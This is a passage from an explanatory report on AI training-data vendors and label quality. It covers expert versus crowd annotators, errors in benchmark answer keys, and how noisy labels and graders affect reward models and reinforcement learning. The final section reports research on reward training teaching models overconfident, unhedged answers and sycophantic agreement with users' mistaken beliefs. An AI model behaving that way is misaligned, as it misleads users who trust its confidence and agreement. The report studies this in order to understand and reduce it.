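Outside checks on vendors are patchy. The US Department of Labor investigated Scale's compliance with pay law but dropped the case in May 2025. Fairwork, a project based at the University of Oxford, rates online work platforms against ten criteria for fair work. The Washington Post reported in 2023 that Scale's Remotasks had met two of them. Fairwork rates whole platforms, so a customer cannot tell from its ratings how a vendor treated the people on one developer's project.

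### Which risks depend on the kind of vendor

Expert vendors usually hold more valuable secrets than low-cost vendors. Legal questions that an unreleased model answers incorrectly reveal much more about its developer's plans than boxes drawn around pedestrians reveal about a carmaker's. Expert vendors also collect more information about their annotators, including video interviews and background checks. They are especially likely to work for direct competitors, because a few AI developers buy most expert data.

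Unpaid time, abrupt cancellations and disputes over contractor status occur at both commodity and expert vendors. Commodity annotators generally earn far less and have fewer alternatives, so it is harder for them to refuse a bad project than for a lawyer with another income. Some also spend their days reading or watching disturbing material.

Paying more does not reliably buy better security. Mercor charges high prices for expert work, yet attackers got in through a tainted update to a free piece of software. A customer that wants part of the price spent on security has to write specific requirements into the contract, such as limits on who can open its files and a date for deleting them, and then check that the vendor meets them.

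## Are experts' labels better than crowd workers' labels?

Choosing between two diagnoses requires a doctor, but the case for experts is much weaker when labellers only have to pick the better of two chatbot answers. In the main direct comparison, experts and crowd workers often disagreed, but the data cannot show which group was right. The experts also disagreed with each other about half the time.

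### The same answers, judged by both groups

The comparison uses MultiPref, a 2024 data set of 10,461 pairs of answers from six language models. Two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each pair on a five-point scale. The MultiPref paper assumes that annotators within a group do not vary, and leaves testing this to others. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) tested it and found that the two experts judging a pair disagreed 50.1% of the time.

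When two experts disagree, there is no majority, so an arbitrary tie-breaking rule would decide the experts' label on half the items. Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 items where the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowd workers. The experts' label differed from the crowd workers' label on 23.6% of these items. The two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of the 2,885 items (about 265). In the remaining disagreements, one group picked a winner and the other called a tie.

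Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum because items on which everyone in a group agrees are probably easier than average. Across all 10,461 items, the figure ranges from 2.5% to 29.8% depending on the tie-breaking rule. Counting every split as a tie gives 2.5%, which is the same 265 or so items as a share of the whole data set.

The 9.2% disagreement between experts and crowd workers may have little to do with expertise. Jha also examined MT-Bench, another set of model answers, judged by both its authors and recruited experts. On the 246 items where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the questions and models were different, but these two qualified groups disagreed about as often as experts and crowd workers did.

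Ordinary mistakes could also produce a figure of this size. Suppose there are no ties and all four annotators are equally skilled, each right 82% of the time and making mistakes independently. When the two annotators in each pair agree, the pairs will still name opposite winners about 9% of the time, because two annotators will sometimes agree on the wrong answer.

MultiPref has no answer key, so it cannot show which group was right on the 265 items. The experts may have noticed factual errors that the crowd workers missed. Some items may have no right answer, for example if one reply is more thorough and the other is easier to read. A better test would give both groups questions with known answers, or have other specialists judge the disputed items without knowing which reply each group had chosen.

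### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Jha ranked the six models by how often they won, and the order was the same with the experts' labels as with the crowd workers'. The rankings can match even when individual labels differ, because a ranking depends on averages, in which many changes cancel out. Suppose experts prefer model A to model B in 600 of 1,000 comparisons, and crowd workers reverse 92 of those choices, 50 that favoured A and 42 that favoured B. A still wins 592 comparisons and stays ahead of B.

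The six models' win rates were also far enough apart that their ranking was fairly unlikely to change. Switching from experts to crowd workers changed each model's win rate by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Most neighbours in the ranking were at least 2.5 points apart, but one pair was only 0.8 points apart and had a 38% chance of swapping places. When Jha repeatedly redrew the items at random, at least one model changed rank in 28% of the draws. If ten models covered the same range of win rates, the chance of at least one changing rank would be 86%, and with 20 models a change would be almost certain.

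A developer that only wants to pick the best of a few models may therefore get the same answer from cheap labels. But a reward model learns from individual labels, so a stable ranking gives little assurance that cheap labels are good enough to train one. Differences between expert and crowd labels also matter for auditing. Three language models that Jha asked to judge MultiPref pairs agreed with the crowd workers about four to seven percentage points more often than with the experts. A customer that uses a language model to check expert labels might therefore mark experts down for disagreeing with crowd workers.

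### Simple classification

Experts and crowd workers can agree closely when the categories are simple. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), crowd workers labelled TikTok content as anti-immigrant or not, and an expert who could not see their labels judged 120 of the same items. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of them. Agreement was 96.3% on the 81 items where the crowd was unanimous and 71.8% on the 39 where it was split.

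This suggests that having experts check only the items that split the crowd could save money. Eleven of the 14 disagreements between the expert and the crowd were on those 39 items, so an expert who checked only them would have found most of the disagreements with a third of the work, but missed three. The study used only one expert, though, whose label was not necessarily right.

Crowd workers did worse in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), which recruited 165 of them in the United States to classify texts. They consistently agreed less with the study's other human coders than those coders agreed with one another. This may be because researchers' coders know the instructions better, rather than because they have more subject expertise. Misread instructions do cause some crowd errors. In *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026), two of the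 30 crowd workers who labelled opinions in sentences assigned a sentiment to every possible category, whether or not the sentence mentioned it. A short practice round would probably have caught this.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

An annotator's label is also less useful if the same person would give a different one on another day. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such contradictions in two public data sets. One annotator rated the same exchange three times, giving it 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. In that exchange, a chatbot answers "Hello" with an offer of help. Another annotator gave a harm score of 100 out of 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to a reworded version.

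These are extreme cases, but smaller contradictions were common. On three pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 16.7% of annotators' paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. Removing the annotators with the most inconsistent ratings changed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

That figure shows that the choice of annotators matters, but not that the consistent ones were right. They rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the others did, so removing the others made the verdicts stricter. The researchers also simulated panels of five annotators. Drawing panels only from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 prompts, and drawing them only from the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of the changes therefore come from using different people, whether or not they are more consistent.

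The consistency measure is also imperfect. It compares how much an annotator's ratings vary within one theme, such as privacy, with how much they vary across random prompts. An annotator who carefully distinguishes mild privacy questions from dangerous ones could therefore look less consistent than one who rates them all 80.

Annotators' demographic, political and psychological traits explained little of the inconsistency, so a customer who wants consistent annotators should repeat some items during the work instead of choosing them by profile. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether removing inconsistent annotators produces a better reward model.

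### Noise estimates for public data sets

Published estimates of label noise seem to offer an easy comparison between data sets. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated it for five public collections of preference data:

| Data set | Source of labels | Samples | Estimated noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF | People and a language model | 118,251 | 1.44% |
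| HelpSteer | People | 28,264 | 3.58% |
| UltraFeedback | A language model | 97,816 | 6.09% |
| HH-RLHF | People | 321,600 | 38.97% |
| SHP | People | 355,456 | 47.77% |

These estimates don't show that HelpSteer's annotators were eleven times as careful as those who labelled HH-RLHF, Anthropic's data set. Pan and colleagues produced the estimates with Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a trained model's predictions, and no person checked the labels. Cleanlab can miss a mistake that annotators make consistently, because the model learns to predict it, and it can flag a correct label on an unusual item.

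The data sets also record different kinds of judgment. HelpSteer's annotators scored single answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4, while HH-RLHF's annotators chose the better of two answers. The 321,600 samples are twice the number of comparisons in HH-RLHF's training set, so Pan and colleagues probably labelled every chosen answer good and every rejected one bad. If both replies about the kettle were good, the slightly worse one would still be labelled bad, and Cleanlab might flag it even though the annotator chose correctly.

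SHP's labels come from votes on Reddit, so nobody hired or instructed the people who made them. The method probably does not suit that kind of data, since SHP's 47.77%, taken literally, would mean that the votes were barely better than coin flips. The table therefore gives little evidence about whether experts or crowd workers make fewer mistakes.

### Claims about particular vendors

Surge AI bases a more direct claim to better labels on its relabelling of Google's GoEmotions data set. Surge took 1,000 random comments out of 58,000 and asked its own workers whether Google's label was reasonably accurate. They found strong errors in 308. A sample of that size has a margin of error of only about three percentage points, so the main doubt is about how the workers judged the labels. They were shown the existing label, and they worked for a company that sells an alternative. A fairer test would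 have mixed in labels from Surge's own annotators and hidden the source of each.

Google's researchers had described the annotations as high-quality in *GoEmotions* (Demszky, Movshovitz-Attias and colleagues, 2020). But *Agree not to Disagree*, a blog post on the data set, found that annotators agreed unanimously on only 13.6% of comments. With 27 emotions to choose from, some disagreement is normal, and some of Surge's 308 errors may be differences of opinion. Others, such as the label on the cold McDonald's comment, are plain mistakes, but annotators don't need professional expertise to avoid them.

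The other vendor comparison comes from the press, which reported after Meta bought its stake in Scale AI that researchers at Meta preferred data from Surge and Mercor to Scale's. Their preference deserves some weight, because they had tried the products and their employer had a large financial interest in Scale. But no public test has had all three vendors label the same items at the same price. All three also use both specialists and generalists, so even a well-founded preference for Surge would not show that credentials made the difference.

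### How often experts get it wrong

The clearest evidence of experts' mistakes comes from test sets, because outsiders can check them. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) presents a very difficult test of 2,500 questions from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and Scale AI. FutureHouse, a company that builds AI agents for searching scientific literature, checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions with its own software and outside specialists. According to *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers*, peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted 29% (± 3.7 percentage points) of the official answers. The exam's makers then ran their own check and put the error rate at 18%, or 25% under a stricter rule.

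Before publication, the exam's expert reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to verify the answer fully, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that FutureHouse also found support in the literature for about half of the answers, while the verdict on about a fifth depended on interpretation.

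The exam's selection rule made errors more common, because it kept only questions that leading models failed. Suppose experts write 1,000 questions and give the wrong answer to 50. If models solve 90% of the 950 questions with correct answers, the exam keeps 95 of those. It also keeps the 50 faulty ones, because a model that answers them correctly is marked wrong, so the error rate rises from 5% to 34%. Expert vendors face the same problem when customers pay for questions that stump a model.

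Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked the whole exam for Alibaba, a Chinese developer of language models. They passed 668 questions unchanged, repaired 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some repairs fixed only the notation or the worked explanation, and many of the uncertain questions needed specialists whom the team did not have, so the 73% of questions that did not pass unchanged cannot all be counted as having wrong answers. But where the team had corrected the question or the answer, models' accuracy rose by 30 to 40 percentage points.

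*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a newer audit, in which physicists from Yale and elsewhere checked expert-written physics questions. They found faults in 86 of 202 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, 30 of 50 from CMT-Benchmark and 21 of 56 from CritPt. For Humanity's Last Exam, they examined only the 98 questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had repeatedly failed, so the other 104 may contain further faults.

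Many faults were small slips with large effects. One author derived the right formula for a ratio but then made an arithmetic mistake, giving −√2 instead of 2 − √2. Neither quantity in the ratio can be negative, so a careful student could have seen that the answer was impossible. A CritPt question did not specify which of two common conventions to use, and the choice changed the answer by a factor of four. The author probably had one convention in mind and forgot that readers wouldn't know which.

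The auditors did not always agree either. When two of them assessed the same failed question, they gave different verdicts in 56 of 196 cases (28.6%). In 34 of those 56, both thought the model had made no real mistake, and they differed only on whether the question or the automatic grader was at fault. In the other 22, or 11% of the total, they disagreed about whether the model had made a real mistake.

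Several experts can miss the same fault. To make the test SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three software engineers independently review each of 1,699 programming problems, then selected 500. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six engineers later examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve reliably, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the test even if all the others are sound. In one, the grading program required a function name that was not in the instructions. A reviewer could easily overlook this until a correct solution failed.

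OpenAI then recommended a different test, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation later in the year. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. Engineers marked 249 as broken, while a review by AI agents and a researcher marked 200. An independent audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% unsolvable, a narrower category than broken. An automated process drew the tasks from the records of software projects, so the faults are not experts' writing errors. The range of estimates does show that experts can differ widely on what counts as broken.

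These audits do not show that crowd workers would have done better, and most crowd workers could not have written the physics questions. The audits also concentrate on questions that models fail, where faults are more common, so the error rates are probably higher than in ordinary expert work. Still, the audits show that customers should budget for corrections. *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition, was corrected before publication. A trial run of language models flagged 462 questions, and the project's experts found that 112 of them needed fixing.

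### Which questions need an expert?

Expertise should help most when a question has a correct answer that a careful reader cannot work out from the material provided, as with the diagnosis for the patient with chest pain and the legal question with its rubric. Even for such questions, the audits suggest that a customer should pay a second expert to check the first one's answer.

A lawyer's label for the broken kettle refund would be little better than one from a crowd worker who had read the shop's policy and passed a short test. For questions like this, clear instructions and consistent annotators matter more than credentials.

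Coyne argues that annotators need credentials to give evidence about facts, but not to show what a community finds offensive. For that, they can be good judges of the community's views or a representative sample of the community. Professors might agree with one another more than a random sample of the public would, but their labels would show what professors find offensive.

An expert may only add a different opinion on matters of taste, such as which of two accurate explanations reads better. Skilled writers can notice clichés that others miss, but they may still disagree about which story is better. *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (2026) treats such disagreement as part of what developers need to understand, not as an error to remove from the data.

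Many tasks mix these kinds of questions, and Coyne recommends separating them. For the chest-pain answers, a doctor could check the diagnosis, patients could say whether they understood the explanation, and trained generalists could check whether the reply followed the developer's rules on medical advice. If the doctor gives only one overall preference, the developer cannot tell whether it reflects a safer diagnosis or a more pleasant style.

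## What do random labelling errors do to a trained model?

An annotator comparing two replies may click on the wrong one by mistake. Random errors like this partly cancel out over many labels, so a model can still learn the right preference. But this takes more labels, and the number required rises steeply with the error rate.

### How a reward model turns choices into scores

A reward model usually learns its scores from annotators' choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

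P = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of replies A and B to the same question, P is the predicted chance that an annotator prefers A, and exp(z) means 2.718 raised to the power z. P depends only on the gap between the scores, r_A − r_B. A gap of 0 gives a 50% chance, 1 gives 73%, and 2.2 gives 90%. Solving for the gap gives r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

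During training, each label adds a penalty of −ln(the chance that the model gave to the annotator's choice). If the model gave A a 90% chance, the penalty is 0.11 when the annotator chooses A and 2.30 when the annotator chooses B. Training adjusts the scores to lower the average penalty, so labels to which the model gave a low chance change the scores most. When A's score is 2.2 above B's, which gives A a 90% chance, one label for B narrows the gap nine times as strongly as one label for A widens it. If 90 of every 100 annotators prefer A, these effects cancel and the gap stays at 2.2. Most pairs get only one or a few labels, so in practice the effects cancel across many similar pairs.

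### What happens when some labels are reversed

Suppose a share p of careful annotators would prefer the reply that grants the refund, and random slips then reverse a share e of all labels. A label favours the refund if the annotator preferred it and made no slip, or preferred the refusal and slipped:

observed preference = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

If 90% of people prefer the refund (p = 0.9) and 20% of labels are flipped at random (e = 0.2), the refund is preferred in 0.72 + 0.02 = 0.74 of the labels. The reward model then learns a score gap of ln(0.74 / 0.26), or 1.05, instead of the 2.2 it would learn from error-free labels. The refund still gets the higher score, as it would for any e below 0.5. At e = 0.5 the labels split evenly whatever people prefer, and above 0.5 the refund gets the lower score.

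A developer could double every score to restore the gap, but this would also double the random errors in the scores. Reversing a fraction e of the labels multiplies the distance between the observed preference and an even split by 1 − 2e. With e = 0.2, the distance falls from 40 percentage points to 24. Random error in an average falls only with the square root of the number of labels, so the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to compensate, or 2.8 times as many in this example.

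| Labels reversed | Observed preference when the true one is 90% | Learned score gap | Labels needed, compared with error-free ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 2.20 | 1 |
| 10% | 82% | 1.52 | 1.6 times |
| 20% | 74% | 1.05 | 2.8 times |
| 30% | 66% | 0.66 | 6.3 times |
| 40% | 58% | 0.32 | 25 times |
| 45% | 54% | 0.16 | 100 times |

The last column applies to close calls. For a pair with a true preference of 90%, reversing 20% of the labels raises the number needed nearly sixfold, because error-free labels on such a pair vary little. But a clear pair needs few labels without errors, so close calls have more effect on how many labels to order.

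### When more labels make up for errors

Collecting more labels is a good way to make up for errors when they are rare and equally likely on every item. A customer could replace 10,000 error-free labels with about 16,000 that have a 10% error rate. At a 40% error rate, the customer would need 250,000 labels, and enough new questions and answers for people to compare.

Buying more labels does not fix errors that cluster on hard items. Suppose a batch has 20% errors overall, but the rate is 10% on the easier three quarters of the pairs and 50% on the hardest quarter. The easier pairs need 1.6 times as many labels as they would without errors. The model learns nothing from the hardest pairs, however many labels they get, because those labels are no better than coin flips. An audit that reports only the average would not distinguish this batch from one with 20% errors throughout. Where most annotators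 choose wrongly, as with the persuasive but mistaken diagnosis, extra labels make the model worse.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested the effect of clustered label errors by reversing 30% of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data set. Reversing labels at random changed a small reward model's choice on about 20% of test pairs. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed its choice on 40%, almost as many as randomly reversing half the labels. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed 23%. The smallest-gap test is harsher than real life because Wu reversed every label on those hard pairs, while confused annotators would get about half of them right.

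### Tests with reversed preference labels

Early tests suggested that reward models can tolerate many labelling errors. In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) on four public data sets. They concluded that performance held up until they reversed 30% to 40% of the labels. With 30% reversed, the models kept between 79% and 95% of their best accuracy.

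The lower figure, 79% of the best accuracy, is a larger loss than it appears, because guessing gets half of the pairs right. A model whose best accuracy was 70% would fall to 55%, only five points better than guessing. Shen and colleagues also found that the models' predicted probabilities moved towards 50% as noise increased, as the Bradley-Terry formula implies.

Finished language models show a similar pattern. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), adding ten percentage points of noise lowered performance by less than ten points when noise was below 30%, but by 20 to 30 points when it was above 40%. Training still improved the models at 45% noise but made them slightly worse at 50%. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) cites a 30% loss of performance from 10% more reversals, but that figure fits only the noisiest part of the range.

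*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced labels with random ones instead of reversing them. The reward model's score on RewardBench, a test of choosing the better answer, fell from 0.843 to 0.804 with 25% random labels and to 0.757 with 50%. About half of random labels are correct by chance, so this is equivalent to reversing roughly 12% and 25% of the labels.

Accuracy can look stable because it measures only which reply scores higher, not by how much. Wu trained reward models with 86 million and 2 billion parameters on HH-RLHF's 160,800 pairs. Reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average score gap between replies in the smaller model, and reversing 33% halved it in the larger one. These results roughly match the formula for random errors, which predicts that the gap should halve at 19% for a pair with a true preference of 90% and at 25% for a pair with almost no preference either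 way. Yet reversing 10% of the labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points. It also made longer answers score somewhat better, although random reversals favour neither long nor short answers.

A customer who tracks only accuracy could therefore miss a serious fault. Wu cites a scoring bug in the UltraFeedback data set, which people found only months after release, by reading the data. Correcting it changed the preferred answer in nearly half of the examples.

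Asking annotators to explain their choices may not reveal such faults either. Wu had 50 people choose between AI answers, then sometimes showed them the answer they had rejected as if they had chosen it. In 91% of 200 such cases, they wrote a justification without noticing the swap.

Weaker scores also lead to worse output. For each of 200 prompts, Wu had a small language model write up to 64 answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. When half of the reward model's training labels were reversed, this method was no better than picking an answer at random. The faulty model's scores still rose as the number of answers grew, so a developer who watched only those scores would have thought the answers were steadily improving. However, Wu measured the answers' quality with a reward model trained on the original labels, not with human judges.

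### False passes and false failures

Graders in RL environments make mistakes too. In the shop's mock help desk, a grader might reward a refund of the wrong amount (a false pass) or reject a correct refund because the model wrote "£30" instead of "30.00" (a false failure).

Many developers train on such grades with a method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). The model attempts each question several times, and training strengthens the attempts that score above the group's average. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how wrong grades affect this process. Their result depends on one number:

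J = 1 − false-pass rate − false-failure rate

If a grader passes 10% of wrong attempts and fails 20% of right ones, J is 0.7, the difference between its pass rates for right attempts (80%) and wrong ones (10%). When both error rates equal e, J is 1 − 2e, the same factor that shrinks preference labels.

Rad and colleagues predict that wrong grades only slow learning as long as J is above zero, and the model eventually becomes as accurate as it would with a perfect grader, but that training makes the model worse if J is below zero. They saw this switch when training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python code. Their theory also suggests that false failures do more harm late in training, when nearly all attempts are right and most reported failures are therefore false. Doubling the length of training cuts the remaining wrong answers to a quarter if there are no false failures, but only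 to a half if there are.

If wrong grades only slow learning, more computing should make up for them. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* by training versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. The grader failed between 0% and 50% of right answers and passed between 0% and 50% of wrong ones, in steps of ten percentage points. The models attempted each question 8, 16 or 32 times, which made 108 runs for each model size. An exact grader measured the accuracy of every trained model.

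Extra attempts raised accuracy but did not make up for the grading errors. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' fitted curve for the larger model implies that doubling the attempts raises accuracy by 3.4 points, while error rates of 40% in both directions lower it by about 18. Going from 8 attempts to 32 would therefore recover about 7 of the 18 points, but a model with a perfect grader would gain the same 7 points from the extra attempts.

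A further test allowed up to 64 attempts. With 64 attempts and 30% grading errors in both directions, the larger model beat one that had a perfect grader but only 4 attempts. More computing can therefore compensate for grading errors, but here it took 16 times as many attempts. The experiment does not refute Rad and colleagues' prediction about unlimited training, because each run went through the questions only once, although progress had levelled off by then.

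Mitsuhashi and colleagues also conclude that false failures hurt more than false passes, but their evidence is weak. They ran each combination only once, and the fitted curves for the two models give opposite results. With 50% errors of a single kind, the larger model's curve gives accuracy 2.3 points lower for false failures, while the smaller model's gives accuracy 4.4 points lower for false passes. The larger model's curve also implies that 30% errors of either kind alone would raise accuracy by about eight points, which is probably a side effect of fitting a simple curve to a steep drop.

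### Errors that change and errors that stay

Two other studies from 2026 have titles that state opposite conclusions. For *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters on short Python problems. With grader error rates up to 20%, the model's average score stayed within about one point of the 89% it reached with a perfect grader, and at 30% it was about two points lower. These differences are smaller than the uncertainty, since the true effect at 20% errors could be anything from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. All three researchers work for the vendor Handshake AI, which benefits if customers accept imperfect graders.

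The kind of error also made this test easier. When the grader erred on a question, it inverted the result of every attempt at that question, which reversed the whole ranking of the attempts. Correct rankings outweigh such errors over time. When Plesner and colleagues instead inverted 10% of individual attempts, the best score fell by 3.6 points, though they ran this version only twice. They also drew new errors each time a question came up, so a question graded wrongly once would probably be graded correctly later.

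A wrong answer in a vendor's data set is the same each time the model trains on it. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, studied errors of this kind in maths problems with a 7-billion-parameter model. Training on only wrong answers left accuracy 8% to 10% lower than training on correct ones. Earlier researchers had reported much smaller losses, but Zhu and Kang found that at least 16% of the supposedly wrong answers in the earlier data were right.

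The two studies disagree less at error rates that a customer might accept. With 10% wrong answers, Zhu and Kang measured a loss of only about 1.5%. Their wrong answers also came from the model they were training, so the model already tended to give those answers and was rewarded for repeating its mistakes. A model would be less likely to reproduce a specialist's arithmetic error, which would mostly cause correct answers to be marked wrong.

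### Training methods that tolerate noise

A developer that knows the error rate e can train the reward model to predict the observed preference, (1 − 2e)P + e, instead of P. The model then recovers the full gap of 2.2 from labels that favour the refund 74% of the time. But the correction doesn't restore the information lost to errors, so the developer still needs 2.8 times as many labels. The correction also assumes that every item has the same error rate, whereas *When Human Preferences Flip* estimates the chance that each item's label is reversed during training.

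Zhu and Kang tested a similar correction and four other alternatives to standard GRPO on data where half of the answers were wrong. The correction helped little, even though they gave it the true error rate. None of the five methods improved accuracy by more than 2% on all their tests, and all five stayed 3.1% to 7.3% below a model trained on correct answers.

When several people label each pair, a developer can give less weight to unreliable annotators. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use everyone's votes to estimate the most likely true preference for each pair. They then rate each annotator by how well their votes match those estimates, recalculate the preferences with more weight on reliable annotators, and repeat until the estimates stop changing. During training, they give less weight to pairs on which reliable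 annotators disagree.

Huang and colleagues applied this to the MultiPref data set. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 improved from 43.7% to 46.6% on Arena-Hard, a test that compares a model's answers to difficult requests with those of an older GPT-4. Just removing the labels annotators were least sure of raised the score to 45.2%, about half the gain for much less effort. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the full method lowered the score from 78.2% to 77.1%, although it helped on another test. Like other checks based on agreement, the method can miss mistakes that annotators share.

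Developers can also look for suspect labels without knowing who made them. Pan and colleagues compare each label with those on similar items and leave out the ones that fit worst. In a safety data set where they had deliberately reversed some labels, this filtering reduced squared error by 24% to 30% in reward models built on language models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters. It worked best when the share of labels left out roughly matched the share that were wrong, so a customer would first have to estimate the error rate from an audit.

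*RLTHF* (2025) goes further and reverses the labels that conflict with a reward model's scores, which were 25% of the labels in HH-RLHF and 20% of those in a set of Reddit summaries. On balance, this improved the trained models. However, a reward model's scores are also likely to conflict with correct labels on hard items, and reversing those labels would make the customer's most expensive judgments wrong.

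### Do larger models cope better?

Most of these experiments used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, far smaller than the leading commercial ones. Size may help a little, since Wu's larger reward model tolerated twice as many reversals as the smaller one, although the two also had different designs. But in Shen and colleagues' tests, a reward model built on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 lost more of its accuracy on HH-RLHF than one with 350 million parameters.

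The best evidence on large models comes from Zhu and Kang's second experiment, which used real human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a data set for turning questions into database queries, and found errors in 372 of them. One researcher corrected each faulty example and another checked the correction. They trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, on the original and the corrected versions. Accuracy was 5.7% to 12.1% lower with the original versions, and even the largest models were affected.

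This experiment cannot show how a very large model would respond to random errors at a rate of 5% or 10%, because an error rate of 62% is far higher than a careful customer would accept and human mistakes are not random. Developers of the strongest models also buy questions that their models fail. Wrong answer keys are especially common among these questions, so a vendor's usual error rate may understate the error rate in such an order.

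## What do consistent labelling errors teach a model?

Random labelling errors partly cancel out, but errors shared by most annotators do not. For example, if most annotators mistakenly choose whichever reply sounds more confident, the reward model learns to score confident-sounding replies higher, and further training pushes the language model to write them.

### From a hurried annotator to an overconfident model

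Suppose a customer asks the shop to refund a kettle that began to leak after 50 days. One reply says, "Yes, we will refund you in full." The other says, "I'm not sure this counts as delivery damage. Could you send a photo?" The second is better because the shop's 60-day rule covers only damage in delivery. An annotator short of time may not open the policy and may choose the first because it sounds clear and helpful.

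Suppose 60% of annotators choose the confident reply without checking the policy, while the other 40% check it and choose the careful reply nine times out of ten. The confident reply then wins 64% of the labels (0.60 + 0.40 × 0.10), and under the Bradley-Terry formula the reward model scores it 0.58 higher. If the same 60% had been just as careless but chosen at random, the careful reply would have won 66% of the labels and received the higher score.

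Training then exaggerates the preference. Developers usually train the language model to raise its scores without moving too far from its earlier behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse an idealised version of this process. If all replies of one kind get the same score, their result simplifies to:

new odds = old odds × exp(β × score gap)

β measures how strongly training optimises for the score. A model that starts out giving confident and careful replies equally often ends up giving the confident one 64% of the time at β = 1, 91% at β = 4 and 99% at β = 8. Labellers chose the careful reply more than a third of the time, but at β = 8 the model almost never gives it. The model also learns to leave out "I'm not sure" whether or not it knows the answer, so it sounds just as sure when it is guessing.

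*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) found signs of each step in real data and models. In the public preference data behind an open reward model, hedges such as "I think" were slightly more common in the texts annotators rejected (5.02%) than in those they chose (4.47%). The reward model penalised hedges much more heavily. Given only the opening words of an answer, it scored plain openings 4.03 on average, emphatic ones 0.82 and hedged ones −1.86. Taken literally, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings means annotators would choose the plain one more than 99% of the time. Their actual preference was far weaker, though a reward model may behave differently when it scores a whole answer.

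The language models changed in the same direction. Versions of GPT-3 and Llama 2 without RLHF hedged more often than they used emphatic phrases such as "I'm certain", and versions with RLHF did the opposite. The annotators were biased against admissions of doubt but had not rewarded emphasis, since they slightly preferred plain statements to emphatic ones. But readers treat a plain statement as a confident one. In an experiment with 25 people, participants relied on plain answers nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones.

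Newer reward models have the same fault. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five, including the one that led a popular ranking at the time. All five scored a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge. Adding a hedge to the correct answer reduced the models' accuracy in choosing it over a wrong one by an average of 22.6%. Fein and colleagues reduced this bias by removing the signal for hedging from the models' internal calculations, with no significant loss of accuracy on a general test.

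Finished models still leave most of their wrong answers unhedged. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), models hedged 24.7% of their wrong answers, although they used assertive language in only 2.1%. They hedged 11.1% of their right answers, so a hedged answer was more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one. Hedges were still a poor warning, because 40.2% of unhedged answers were wrong. The study did not trace the lack of hedging to labels, and a model can also sound sure because it has no good estimate of its own accuracy.

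### Flattery and agreement

Annotators can also favour replies that agree with the user. Sharma and co-authors found this preference in 2023, even after allowing for the replies' truthfulness and other qualities. A model trained on these preferences can learn to endorse a user's mistaken belief instead of correcting it, which AI researchers call sycophancy.

To see whether reward models had learned this, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer, and generated 64 replies to each that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the error. On roughly 30% to 40% of the questions, reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. The researchers then had a language model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies increased agreement on the questions where agreeing replies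 had scored higher on average, and reduced it on the others.

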